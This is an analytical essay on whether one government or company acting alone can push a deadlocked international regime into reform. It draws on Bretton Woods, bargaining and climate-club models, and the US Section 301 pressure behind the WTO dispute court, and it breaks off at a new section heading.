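# Can a unilateral move by one actor force a stalled multilateral regime to reform?

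## What would it mean for one actor to force a reform?

On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. That exchange had anchored the Bretton Woods system, the postwar arrangement under which member countries kept their currencies at fixed rates against the dollar. Within two years the fixed-rate system had ended.

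Before the Bretton Woods system collapsed, the leading economies spent months failing to settle their differences, as Subacchi (2011) recalls in *Lessons from the Collapse of Bretton Woods*, and then one of them acted alone. Similar episodes have occurred in trade, tax, shipping, aviation, the law of the sea and arms control. Talks on a new rule stall, one government, bloc or company acts without the others' consent, and sometimes the others then accept a rule they had refused for years. Sometimes they still refuse, or the old rules collapse and nothing replaces them. The same question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Could one government, or one of the companies that build such models, trigger binding international rules? The answer depends on what counts as a move, what counts as a reform, and how much of the reform an observer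 can fairly credit to the move.

### What a regime is, and why it stalls

Political scientists call the arrangement that governs one international subject a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which the participants' expectations converge. *Multilateralism* (Ruggie) calls a regime multilateral if it coordinates three or more states by general principles of conduct, regardless of what would suit each state in a particular case. In practice, such a regime consists of treaties, the institutions that run them, and the decision rules by which members change either. Some of the rules are binding, meaning that states have a legal duty to follow them. Declarations and voluntary pledges are not binding, and a state that wants to look cooperative while giving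 up little will often prefer them.

A regime has stalled when its members have tried to change its rules but cannot reach the agreement that its decision rule requires, so an old regime that nobody has tried to change does not count. Manulak (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on how international institutions change, gives two examples that fit this definition: the efforts to reform the United Nations Security Council, and the talks on updating World Trade Organization rules to deal with state-owned enterprises and digital trade barriers.

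Regimes stall partly because of their decision rules. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no member objects, so the member that likes it least sets the limit of what can pass. Other rules give only a few members this power to block. Article 108 of the UN Charter requires two thirds of the members to ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so an amendment to remove their veto needs the consent of all five.

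A holdout is a party whose refusal prevents an agreement or makes it ineffective. A party can make an agreement ineffective without a formal veto. If the largest producer of a pollutant stays out of a treaty on it, the treaty can enter into force and still achieve little. Holdouts are often content with the existing rules, which already favour them. For example, Truman (2017) points out in *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System* that Bretton Woods placed essentially no rules on countries with trade surpluses. A surplus country could therefore lose a good deal by agreeing to more even-handed rules.

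But regimes also stall when every member would gain from a change. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains this by splitting cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then have to enforce it, because each can gain for a while by cheating. Earlier theorists concentrated on enforcement and concluded that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepts this but adds that the same long horizon makes bargaining harder. If an agreement will bind for decades, each state has more to gain from getting the terms it prefers, and so more reason to hold out until the other side concedes.

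His model has two states and two feasible deals, placed on a scale from 0 to 1. A deal at point $z$ is worth $z$ a year to state 1 and $1-z$ to state 2, so state 1 wants the higher deal, $x$, and state 2 the lower one, $y$. While they have no agreement they lose $c_1$ and $c_2$ a year. The discount rate $r$ measures how little they care about the future. Each state chooses how long to hold out, and whichever quits first concedes the better deal. If they do not settle at once, the expected time until agreement is

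$$\tau = \frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}.$$

If $x$ is 1, $y$ is 0, both costs of going without a deal are 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the expected wait is one year. Fearon calculates that even in the least efficient equilibrium, the two states settle within that year about 63 percent of the time, so the model does not predict deadlock everywhere. Halving the discount rate doubles the wait to two years, while doubling both costs instead cuts it to six months. These costs are part of what negotiators call the no-agreement outcome, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. A unilateral move works mainly by changing that outcome.

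Uncertainty adds a further reason to wait. A state that can live without a deal will hold out longer than one that cannot, and neither side knows for sure which kind it is facing, so holding out also serves as evidence of strength. Fearon finds this reasoning in a June 1955 memo in which the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, so Washington should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon sees the same pattern in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, in which the United States and the European Community let the deadline on American negotiating authority pass three times while each pressed the other to back down over farm subsidies.

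Fearon acknowledges that his model leaves out a good deal. It allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually split the difference. If they can do that and also know each other's costs, the standard models predict immediate agreement. Once each side has private information, bargaining theory makes no clear prediction. Fearon also lists ordinary sources of delay, such as the complexity of the subject, scientific disagreement, and the time it takes to build a coalition at home. With more than two parties, a state that holds out also risks the others concluding a deal without it, though this risk restrains only states that the agreement can do without. France and Germany raised the prospect of going ahead without Britain when talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on the common market, bogged down.

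Two other conditions look like a waiting game from outside but have different causes. In the first, states expect that nobody could monitor or enforce a deal. Fearon's model then predicts talks about monitoring, vague commitments that nobody takes very seriously, or no talks at all. He thinks this describes some of the arms control diplomacy of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection. But he gives more weight to the waiting game, since President Dwight Eisenhower and Dulles saw the arms race as costly but expected the Soviet Union to back down first. Where enforcement is the obstacle, making delay more harmful to members does little, because they are not holding out for better terms. The second condition is a problem of timing. Manulak argues that reform takes a large investment of staff, money and political attention, which no government wants to make until it expects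 the others to make it too. Members may all prefer new rules and still put off the work year after year because they have no common date for doing it.

### Five kinds of move

A unilateral move is an act that one state, bloc or company takes without the others' consent and that affects what they can gain or lose. Speeches and proposals do not count. Governments have used five kinds of unilateral move against stalled regimes, each relying on a different source of leverage.

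- An economic threat imposes or promises a loss until the others concede. Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on dutiable imports in the same 1971 speech, and said he would lift it when other countries ended what he called unfair exchange rates.
- A market-access rule is a domestic law that foreigners must obey in order to sell, land or dock in the territory. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 demanded double hulls of new oil tankers calling at American ports.
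- A legal claim asserts a right that the existing rules do not clearly grant. Canada in 1970 claimed the power to control pollution from ships up to 100 nautical miles off its Arctic coast.
- Refusal or blockade withholds something the regime needs, such as a ratification, a vote or a budget payment. The Havana Charter of 1948, a set of proposed world trade rules, never came into force because the United States refused to ratify it, according to *From the Postwar World Economy to the Modern World Economy, 1973–2023*.
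- Self-restraint gives something up before anyone else has agreed to do so. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, when no treaty yet banned their possession.

These types of move can overlap. Nixon's 1971 package, for example, combined a threat (the surcharge) with a refusal (to pay out gold), but the differences still affect what happens next. The mover wants to trade a threat away, and the others know that it also hurts the mover's own importers. A market-access rule can stay in place permanently, and foreign companies may comply with it while their governments agree to nothing. A legal claim gains strength if other states copy it or fail to protest. Refusal is easy to keep up but rather bad at producing anything new, as the Havana Charter shows. Self-restraint puts no direct pressure on anyone, so a mover will often turn it into a conditional commitment, a promise to do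 something if others do the same, or until a stated date.

### Five outcomes

The mover hopes for a binding reform close to what it asked for. Probably more often, the others extract something in return, and the binding rule is weaker than the mover wanted. Willing states may also bypass the regime by making a new agreement among themselves, outside the body where the talks have stalled. How to rate a bypass is a matter of judgement, because it may draw in the absent states later or leave the worst offenders permanently outside. Sometimes nothing changes, an outcome that is easy to overlook because few people write histories of it. A move can also damage the regime, so that members stop following the old rules and have no new ones to follow.

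How successful a unilateral move looks also depends on when one judges it. In December 1971, four months after Nixon's speech, ten leading financial powers agreed on a new set of fixed rates, and Nixon called it the most significant monetary agreement in history. Truman writes that it was in shambles fifteen months later. Citéco, the economics museum in Paris, dates the general floating of currencies to March 1973 and its formal recognition to the Jamaica Accord of 1976. An observer could have judged the same move a success in late 1971, damaging in 1973, and by 1976 the source of a new settlement rather unlike the one Washington had sought.

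### How to judge whether the move did it

Comparing such cases requires the same five facts about each: what was stalled, what the actor lost by making the move, how the move affected the others, what rule resulted, and what else could explain the result. The last is the hardest to establish, because a reform that follows a unilateral move might have happened anyway.

The order of events can rule out some claims that a move forced a reform, but it can't establish one. If other actors had begun to shift before the move, the move cannot have started the shift. West Germany let the mark float in May 1971, three months before Nixon's announcement, and Canada had floated its dollar a year before that, so the system of fixed rates was already breaking down.

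Better evidence comes from what negotiators said at the time, in minutes, cables and recordings, because memoirs tend to make decisions seem tidier than they were. Butkiewicz and Ohlmacher (2021) used Nixon's secret White House tapes in *Ending Bretton Woods*. The Economic History Society's account of their research, also titled *Ending Bretton Woods*, reports that Nixon agreed to the plan on 12 August, before the Camp David weekend when he is usually said to have decided, and that he then wavered over gold. Evidence of this quality is rare, and it comes from the government that made the move, so it can show why that government acted. Showing that the move worked requires records from the governments that gave way, ideally with officials saying that they would have kept refusing without it.

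Other explanations for a reform need the same scrutiny as the favoured one. Wars, depressions and other shocks have driven many of the largest institutional changes, and a shock often prompts the unilateral move as well, which makes their effects hard to separate. A reform's timing may also reflect a routine event such as an anniversary, so anyone crediting the reform to one government's boldness should first check for one. Manulak examined the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, whose process produced three environmental conventions, and found no crisis or sudden scientific advance that would explain the date. Most of the problems had been building for at least a decade. The summit took place in 1992 mainly because that was twenty years after the first UN conference on the environment, in Stockholm.

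We also need to estimate what would probably have happened without the unilateral move. We can't observe this, but we can check whether the old arrangement was failing by itself, whether the other members had already drafted a reform, and whether similar regimes changed at about the same time without a push. For Bretton Woods, the first question has a fairly clear answer. Truman holds that short-term capital flows ended the system because they could force central banks to buy billions of dollars a day to defend their exchange rates. On that view, fixed rates would have ended sooner or later under any president, and Nixon's decision determined the date and some of the terms.

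An actor literally forces a reform if the reform would not have happened without its move, the others had no tolerable way to refuse, and the actor got roughly what it wanted. The 1971 decision fits the third condition poorly, because the officials at Camp David neither intended nor expected to end the system. Most cases support the weaker claim that one actor's move contributed to a change by bringing it forward, shifting its terms, or making a holdout's position harder to maintain.

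## How can one actor's move change what the others accept?

A unilateral move can end a deadlock without changing the proposed reform, but it has to change what happens if the actors don't agree. A small numerical example shows how much this outcome matters.

### A bargain between two governments

Suppose governments A and B share a set of rules that neither can change without the other's consent. The existing rules are worth 4 a year to A and 6 to B. A proposed reform would give A 7 and B 5. It would raise their combined total from 10 to 12, but B would lose 1, so B blocks it.

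A now acts alone, perhaps by shutting out goods made under the old rules. While this lasts, A gets 4.5 and B gets 3. B can no longer get its earlier 6, so it accepts the reform, which gives it 5 rather than 3. A's 4.5 matters as much as B's 3, because it is more than the 4 A had before. A therefore has no reason to back down if B refuses, and B can work this out.

Instead of applying pressure, A could have paid B 1.5 a year for its consent, leaving A with 5.5 and B with 6.5. Governments sometimes do this. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded partly because poor countries received payments for replacing those chemicals, as Heal and Kunreuther (2011) note in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*. But pressure may leave the mover better off. Suppose A and B can pay each other and always split the gain from a deal equally. Before the move, a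 deal gives A 5 and B 7. After the move, they have only 7.5 between them without a deal, so the reform adds 4.5, and an equal split gives A 6.75 and B 5.25. They adopt the same reform either way, but the move shifts 1.75 a year from B to A.

If acting alone leaves A with 3 instead of 4.5, the move probably fails. It still hurts B, but B can see that A would rather go back to the old rules and get 4, so B waits. In Fearon's waiting game, A has made delay worse for itself as well as for B, and B has little reason to concede first.

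Retaliation can produce the same result. A starts out with 4.5, but B's countermeasures push it down to 3.5, so A retreats and the two return to 4 and 6. The countermeasures presumably hurt B too. If they take B from 3 to 2.5, B can bear that for a while, because a retreat by A restores the full 6. An actor considering a move therefore has to estimate how the move would affect the others, what they could do in return, and for how long.

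### Why consent does not prove gain

In the version that works, B signs voluntarily but ends up with 5, having started with 6. Its signature therefore doesn't show that the reform was good for everybody. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber warns against that inference in *Ruling the World* (2000). He argues that states join international institutions that leave them worse off than before, and then stay in them, because the winners have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still benefit if the losers opted out. His cases are European monetary unification and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Gruber's *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2009) adds that the architects of Europe's monetary regime could "remove that status quo from the set of feasible alternatives." When A acts alone, it likewise removes B's option of keeping the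 status quo.

Gruber's theory depends on A's payoff of 4.5 being greater than 4. Powerful states go ahead because they benefit from it, and the damage to the others may be a side effect. This makes go-it-alone power more reliable than a threat, which leaves the mover worse off if carried out. In a review of Gruber's book, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised its account of why states join international bodies but disagreed with its explanation of why these bodies have grown in number and strength.

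B has lost 1 only if the old rules would have stayed worth 6. Bretton Woods was already failing when Nixon acted, so a government that preferred fixed rates could not have kept the full benefits of the old system by refusing to negotiate. B's consent shows that it preferred the reform to being left outside, but to judge whether it gained overall, we need to estimate how the old rules would have fared.

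### When a good example invites free-riding

Unlike pressure, self-restraint by one actor benefits the others without requiring anything from them in return. They may respond by doing less themselves, which economists call free-riding.

Take two countries that share an atmosphere. Each chooses its abatement $q$, the amount by which it cuts emissions, and both benefit from the total, $Q = q_1 + q_2$, no matter who made the cuts. Each country's payoff is

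$$12Q - \frac{Q^2}{2} - q^2.$$

The first two terms are the benefit of a cleaner atmosphere, which grows more slowly as the total rises. The last is the cost of the country's own cuts. Country 2 takes $q_1$ as given and keeps cutting until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. The extra benefit is $12 - Q$ and the extra cost is $2q_2$, so

$$12 - q_1 - q_2 = 2q_2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q_2 = \frac{12 - q_1}{3}.$$

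Country 1 reasons the same way, so both choose 3, for a total of 6. If country 1 instead commits to 5, country 2's best response falls to 2.33. Country 1 has added 2, but the total rises by only 1.33, to 7.33. Country 1's payoff falls from 45 to about 36, while country 2's rises from 45 to about 56. If they had agreed on 4 each, both would have received 48.

This is a special case of a model in Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues (2018), *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, where the follower offsets a share $b/(b+c)$ of any change in the leader's cuts. Here $b$ measures how quickly the benefit of further cuts falls and $c$ how quickly their cost rises. With $b = 1$ and $c = 2$, the share is one third. A purely selfish country that could commit first would cut about 2.2 instead of 3, because the other country would make up part of the difference.

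Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, showed that an early cut can also spoil a later negotiation. His model has two countries harmed by the same pollutant. Both weigh costs against benefits, but one also gives its own cuts extra value, as it might under pressure from environmental groups. If the two never negotiate, total emissions fall, though by less than the unilateral cut. If they negotiate, they bargain from what each would get without a deal. The early cut weakens the bargaining position of the country that made it and strengthens the other's, and total emissions can end up higher than if neither country had given its cuts extra value. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, quotes Hoel's advice that it "might not be particularly sensible" for an environmental group to push its government into such a cut.

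In the two-country example, once country 1 has bound itself to 5, country 2 gets about 56 without a deal, so it will refuse the even deal worth 48 to each. It might agree to cut 3 if country 1 goes up to 5.3, which would give country 1 about 37 and country 2 slightly more than it had. The total cut would then be 8.3, slightly above the 8 of the even deal. With these numbers, the early cut harms the mover but not the atmosphere. Hoel's worse result needs differently shaped costs and benefits, and he presents it only as a possibility.

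His result also gives governments a reason to delay cuts they would be willing to make anyway, so they have something to trade. Chatterji, Ghosal and colleagues (2009), in *Unilateral Measures and Emissions Mitigation*, warn that using cuts as bargaining chips could slow them down.

### When going first makes the others do more

Free-riding is one of nine reactions that Schwerhoff and colleagues describe. Two others also work against the leader: its lower demand for fuel makes fuel cheaper elsewhere, and dirty industries move to countries with laxer rules. The remaining six lead followers to do more. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to add them up, so Schwerhoff and colleagues leave open whether the net effect is positive. *Will leading by example help in mitigating climate change?*, a comment on an earlier article by Schwerhoff, is less hopeful and criticizes three of the positive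 mechanisms: reciprocity, a higher perceived value of mitigation, and lower costs. We can still identify the conditions under which the net effect changes sign.

Falling costs are the easiest case to calculate. In the two-country example, suppose country 1's effort produces a technology that halves country 2's costs, from $q_2^2$ to $q_2^2/2$. Country 2's best response becomes $(12 - q_1)/2$. When country 1 cuts 5, country 2 now cuts 3.5, more than the 3 it chose at the start. With country 1 cutting 5, any reduction of more than a third in country 2's costs would outweigh free-riding.

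The United States seems to have made the switch to unleaded petrol cheaper for other countries by going first. According to Heal and Kunreuther, the switch involved three fixed costs: finding a substitute for lead, converting refineries, and modifying engines. The United States dealt with the substitute and the engines. Japanese and European carmakers exported so much to America that they had to build suitable engines straight away, which left other countries with little to pay for beyond the refineries. In Italy, even most of that cost had gone before the government acted, because refineries and filling stations had already adapted to serve German tourists. Heal and Kunreuther admit that nobody has formally studied the Italian case, but if they are right, Italy's consent carried little bargaining power by the time the government gave it.

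Costs can also fall, or the penalty for staying out can rise, because more countries have joined. A technical standard, for example, becomes more useful with every new user. Economists call this a network effect, and it makes tipping possible, meaning that a few early movers can shift everyone else from one stable situation to another. Heal and Kunreuther illustrate it with ten countries, numbered 1 to 10, deciding whether to join a treaty. A country that joins gets a payoff equal to the number of others that have joined. One that stays out gets 0.91 times its own number, so country 1 gets 0.91 and country 10 gets 9.1. If nobody has joined, nobody wants to be first. But if country 10 joins anyway, country 1 gets 1 by joining, which is more than 0.91. Once country 1 has joined, country 2 gets 2 by joining, which is more than 1.82. Each remaining country then joins in turn, through country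 9.

Only country 10 can bring in all the others, but it also has the most to lose. It ends with 9, slightly less than the 9.1 it had outside the treaty. Heal and Kunreuther treat membership by all ten as stable, but by their own figures somebody would have to pay country 10 a little to stay. If it left, country 9 would be better off leaving too, then country 8, and so on until no members remained. So a country large enough to get the others to join can probably also break up the treaty by leaving.

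Heal and Kunreuther state three conditions under which the early members of a climate treaty would tip the rest into joining. Joining must get cheaper as membership grows, staying out must not get cheaper, and at some point staying out must cost more than joining. They suggest that shared research costs could meet the first condition, and tariffs on goods from non-members the other two. They concede that the European Union was not enough by itself, since it had adopted climate policies and recruited others without tipping the rest. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes that a leading group set a carbon price and that other countries charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. Each further cut by the leaders would then automatically require more from the rest. Nobody has tried this policy. In Iverson's model, where the United States and the EU form the leading group, global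 cuts come to four and a half times what countries would make without coordination.

A country that goes first can also reveal information to the others. Brandt reverses Hoel's result by assuming that abatement costs are uncertain but the same everywhere, and that one country can find out what they are but can prove it only by cutting emissions. If it finds that costs are low and makes cuts, the others learn that their own costs are low too, and they cut more. If costs are instead specific to each country, a country would prefer the others to believe that its costs are high, because they would then do more to compensate.

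The leader's action has to be large enough to rule out a bluff. In a version by Schwerhoff and colleagues, each country makes either one unit of cuts or none. Suppose a unit is worth 2 to each country and costs the country making it 6 if costs are high. A high-cost country could make a fraction $k$ of its cut, persuade the other to make a full one, and then stop. This would earn it $2(1 + k) - 6k$, which is positive if $k$ is below one half. The other country should therefore believe the leader only if the leader has made at least half its cut in advance. In auctions, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize. Brandt warns that, similarly, the country that goes first is likely to be the one with the highest hopes of how the others will respond, and so the most likely to be disappointed.

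A rule can also change what domestic companies want. A company that has paid to comply has reason to want its foreign competitors to bear the same cost, and one that makes the cleaner product wants a market for it. Kelsey (2014), in *The Green Spiral*, describes how this process repeats. A weak first rule leads some companies to invest in alternatives, which changes their interests and their lobbying. A stricter rule then becomes politically possible, and it brings further investment. After the Montreal Protocol, several leading producers of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, invested heavily in substitutes. Governments then agreed to tighter controls in 1990, almost all the major producers invested, and governments tightened controls again in 1992. Britain, whose companies adapted earlier than France's, also accepted strict rules earlier. Kelsey argues that the Kyoto Protocol, the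 1997 climate treaty, was too weak to start the same process in the United States or China.

The comparison between Britain and France is good evidence because both countries faced the same treaty and the same science. The effect of one government acting alone is less clear. In Kelsey's ozone case, the first push came from an existing treaty. Denmark and California adopted strict climate rules alone and built up industries that profit from them. This explains why the rules lasted and grew stricter at home, but it did not bring about a climate treaty. Dietz, Marchiori and Tavoni reached a similar conclusion from a formal model, summarised in a VoxEU column. When environmental and business groups compete to influence governments, countries may do more unilaterally, but a treaty that is both broad and deep remains difficult to achieve.

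### Commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. A could use this to avoid its first failure, in which acting alone left it with 3 because B held out, expecting A to give in. If A could make it impossible to return to the old rules, for example through a law that its officials have no power to waive, B would have to choose between 3 and 5. B would choose 5, and A would get 7 after at most a short period at 3.

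B must know about the commitment and believe it before binding itself in the opposite direction. A parliament's vow never to accept the reform is also a commitment, and if neither side can back down, both get 3. A's commitment must also allow it to withdraw its measure only in exchange for reform. If the measure is instead permanent and reduces B's payoff by 3 a year whatever B signs, B gets 2 (5 minus 3) with the reform and 3 without it, so B refuses. A measure that A cannot withdraw is completely credible, but A can't use it as a bargaining chip because B can't get it lifted by conceding.

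Conditional commitments, such as Nixon's promise to lift his import surcharge, are a way around this. The EU combined a conditional commitment with an unconditional one in its climate target for 2020, as Chatterji and colleagues describe. It committed to a 20 percent cut regardless of what others did, and offered 30 percent if they matched it. The EU could not trade the first 20 percent for concessions, but committing to it made the offer of a further 10 points easier to believe.

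A permanent move can still lead to reform, though not by being exchanged for it. Once foreign companies have adapted to a market-access rule, their governments may eventually sign a treaty that requires little more than the companies already do. Italy was in roughly this position on unleaded petrol.

### Small steps between rivals

A threat can make things worse between states that already fear each other, since each takes the other's pressure as proof of hostile intentions. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step and takes it without demanding anything first, then invites the other to respond however it likes. If the other side responds, the next step can be bigger. If not, the initiator can try a few more small steps in other fields before stopping. The Belfer Center's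 *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* emphasises that each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. *Unilateral initiatives*, an article on the strategy, distinguishes it from unilateral disarmament, which goes much further. President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and his test-ban diplomacy of 1963 is the best-known application of GRIT.

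GRIT limits what the initiator can lose. If it would lose 10 by giving up a whole class of weapons and getting no response, a first step a tenth of that size risks only 1. But small steps prove little, because a suspicious rival can reason, as in the bluffing example, that a dishonest government would also be prepared to lose 1. Osgood therefore relied on a sequence of steps, each of which adds to what a deceiver would have to give up. The number needed probably depends on how deep the mistrust is, and a government may lose patience or be voted out before completing them.

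The evidence that people return favours comes mainly from laboratories. Schwerhoff and colleagues review experiments in which participants decided how much to pollute or contribute, and cooperation was higher when one of them went first. Leaders helped mainly by coordinating people who would cooperate if others did, and volunteers were more effective than leaders picked at random. Governments might behave the same way, but they answer to voters and generals, and a rival that appears to reciprocate may have been preparing the same step for other reasons. Among competing companies, including AI developers, a rival can also use one company's restraint to take its customers.

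### How to recognise each mechanism in a case

Any of these mechanisms can lead to the same treaty, so the treaty's text will not show which one was at work, but the events leading up to it often will.

| Mechanism | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse no-agreement outcome | Holdouts compare the deal with their new situation, not with the old rules, and ask the mover to lift its measure in return for signing | They had already drafted the concession, or the measure cost them little |
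| Falling costs | Compliance gets cheaper after the move, and foreign companies comply before their governments sign | Costs fell because of investment that began before the move |
| Tipping | Countries join slowly at first and then in a rush, and latecomers mention how many are already in or what outsiders pay | Large holdouts stay out even after most others have joined |
| Information | Other governments revise their own estimates of cost or risk after seeing the mover's results | The same figures were already public |
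| Industry feedback | Companies that fought the rule at home invest to meet it, then lobby for it abroad | They had invested, or changed sides, before the rule existed |
| Reciprocal steps | Each side's concession follows the other's, and the concessions stop when one side stops | The second side had planned its step for reasons of its own |
| Free-riding | Others weaken or postpone their own efforts while the mover carries on | Their efforts had begun to slacken before the move |

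## Did American threats and vetoes reform the world trade system?

Governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947 as a stopgap while they negotiated the Havana Charter. The charter failed, and GATT governed world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. GATT worked well enough for cutting tariffs but badly for settling disputes. A government that believed another had broken the rules could ask for a panel of outside experts to hear the case. But GATT members acted by consensus, so the accused government could block the process.

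Brewster's *Rule-Based Dispute Resolution in International Trade Law* describes four points at which an accused government could stop a case. It could oppose the creation of a panel, refuse to agree on its members, refuse to adopt its report, or block the sanctions. It could also drag out compliance for three years or more. The European Community began blocking reports against it in the late 1970s, and the United States did much the same. Negotiators wrote down the panel procedure in the Tokyo Round of 1979 but left these vetoes in place.

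Under the GATT, a government could stop a ruling against itself. Sykes (1992), in *Constructive unilateral threats in international commercial relations*, doubts that the drafters expected this, because they had included a provision for sanctions. Members authorised sanctions only once, in 1952, for the Netherlands to use against American restrictions on dairy products, and the Dutch never retaliated. Most governments would have liked firmer enforcement against others, but each also valued its own power to block.

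### How Section 301 worked

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 let the United States enforce its trade rights without the GATT's approval. The US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, could investigate a foreign practice on a company's petition or on the office's own initiative. The Trade Representative first had to ask the foreign government for talks. If these failed and a trade agreement covered the practice, the dispute usually went through that agreement's procedure. A government found in violation could avoid punishment by changing the practice or offering trade concessions on other goods. Otherwise the United States could impose tariffs or quotas equal in value to the harm. The law gave the Trade Representative no power to offer anything in return, so the office had to rely on threats in every case.

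Congress strengthened the law in 1988 by requiring retaliation, with some exceptions, when a foreign practice violated a trade agreement. The Trade Representative also had to decide within eighteen months whether there was a violation, even if the GATT panel had not finished. A government that expected to lose had previously benefited from delaying the panel, but a delay of more than eighteen months now left the decision to American officials alone. They rarely had to carry out the threat, and Sykes found that they eventually lifted most of the sanctions they did impose.

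The law also covered practices that no agreement prohibited, if Washington considered them "unreasonable or discriminatory" and a burden on American commerce. This let American officials press other countries over matters the GATT hardly dealt with, such as patents and copyrights. Taylor, in *The Limits of Economic Power*, argues that between 1985 and 1995 the United States used Section 301 partly to set the agenda for the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994.

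Using Section 301 carried risks for the United States. The sanctions arguably broke GATT rules, so the target could retaliate. Tariffs also raised prices for American buyers. Sykes observes that threats work best when a large country makes them against a small one, which can't retaliate very strongly. The European Community was large enough to retaliate strongly.

### Were the threats defensible?

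Sykes defends the American threats with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cheating. Two governments each choose high or low trade barriers every month, and neither sees the other's choice until the month is over. Suppose each gets 3 when both choose low and 1 when both choose high. If only one chooses high, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A government therefore gains 2 in the first month by cheating, but if the other responds with high barriers, the cheat loses 2 in every month that they last. A government that expects more than one month of retaliation has no reason to cheat if it cares about later months nearly as much as the present one. Without a court, such retaliation is the main way to enforce an agreement, and smaller countries also benefit if it makes large ones keep their promises.

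Sykes supports threats only within limits. He wants retaliation to match the harm, because the GATT itself let a government withdraw a concession if it accepted an equivalent loss. He also wants the retaliating country to wait for an impartial ruling where it can get one, because most violations involved disputed readings of vague rules, and without a ruling a powerful government could enforce whichever reading suited it. Where no agreement prohibited the practice, he supports threats only in limited cases, such as when a country raises its trade barriers or exploits an ambiguity. He concedes that threats can set off trade wars, so their value depends on their results in practice.

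In a 1990 essay on the strengthened Section 301, the trade lawyer Robert Hudec accepted that American retaliation could break GATT law and considered whether a government may break the law to get it changed. His concept of "justified disobedience" allows this when the legal system is deadlocked and the government has tried in good faith to negotiate a remedy. That gives the United States a reasonable defence for retaliating after another country had blocked a panel. The defence is much weaker for punishing practices that GATT rules allowed, and the United States had blocked panel reports too.

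The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called the American policy "aggressive unilateralism", which became the title of a 1990 book he edited with Hugh Patrick. He objected that the United States acted as both accuser and judge, and demanded concessions without giving any. A frightened government might also open its market to American companies at the expense of cheaper suppliers from less powerful countries. During the Uruguay Round, participants urged Washington to abolish Section 301, and the GATT's director-general called it "a good example of what our world could come to" if the talks failed. Because other governments disliked Section 301, American negotiators could offer restraint in using it as a valuable concession.

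### The bargain of 1994

By December 1990, when the round temporarily broke down, negotiators had already drafted most of a new system. The final version, the Dispute Settlement Understanding, reversed the consensus rule. Members now adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, which is unlikely. The same rule made panels and sanctions nearly automatic. Because a bad ruling would now be hard to block, the negotiators added an Appellate Body of seven experts, three of whom would hear each appeal.

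In exchange, Article 23 bars a member from declaring on its own that another has broken WTO rules. It has to bring a case and wait for a panel or the Appellate Body to rule. When Congress considered the agreement in 1994, the administration argued that Section 301 could stay, as the International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Dispute Settlement Understanding)* records. The law already told the Trade Representative to use the agreed procedure first, and Article 23 did not apply to matters outside the new agreements. So the United States kept the law but gave up its most contentious use. Brewster describes how this weakened the American position in a dispute over Japan's market for photographic film. Once a panel had found for Japan in 1998, Washington had much less power to press for changes there.

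The new system still left a good deal to bargaining. A panel cannot order a country to change its laws. The loser can comply, offer compensation or put up with retaliation, and the retaliation covers only harm that continues after the time allowed for compliance. Suppose an illegal quota costs foreign exporters $120 million a year. The case, including an appeal, might last sixteen months, and the country might then have another fifteen to comply. The exporters would lose $310 million in that time, and the country might pay nothing for it. Brewster points out that countries with small markets, such as Costa Rica, may be unable to retaliate effectively even after they win.

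### Did the threats produce the court?

The United States wanted a court, which complicates the idea that it forced one on the world. It had used GATT procedures more than any other country, and Congress had made a stronger system one of its main objectives for the round. Brewster finds this puzzling, because a country with such a large market usually does better by bargaining case by case. She suggests that presidents wanted outside rulings to strengthen their position against a Congress that wanted to protect local industries.

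These motives explain why Washington asked for a court, but not why other governments agreed to it. According to Brewster, American negotiators pressed for a strong court over the resistance of the other major industrialised governments. Section 301 is a plausible reason those governments changed their minds, because without an agreement the United States would go on judging their trade practices and imposing tariffs.

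The final terms fit this explanation. Article 23 restricts the conduct that the other governments had complained about. Brewster reports that American negotiators insisted on a timetable of at most sixteen months so that WTO rulings would arrive before Section 301 required the United States to act. The cap on retaliation also matches the one in Section 301.

But the order of events allows for other causes. The round began two years before Congress strengthened Section 301 in 1988, so the new law cannot have started it. Dispute settlement had also been changing gradually. In 1989 members adopted interim rules that made it harder to block a panel, though a losing government could still block the report. The timing is consistent with both pressure from the American law and a reform already under way. The final agreement also covered many subjects besides disputes, so a government might have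 accepted the court in return for gains elsewhere.

Without European or Japanese records showing that officials would otherwise have kept their veto, the reasonable conclusion is that American threats shaped the terms of the court and probably made other governments more willing to accept it. Those governments also had their own reason to agree, because they obtained a restriction on the United States that they had wanted for years.

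### How one veto disabled the court

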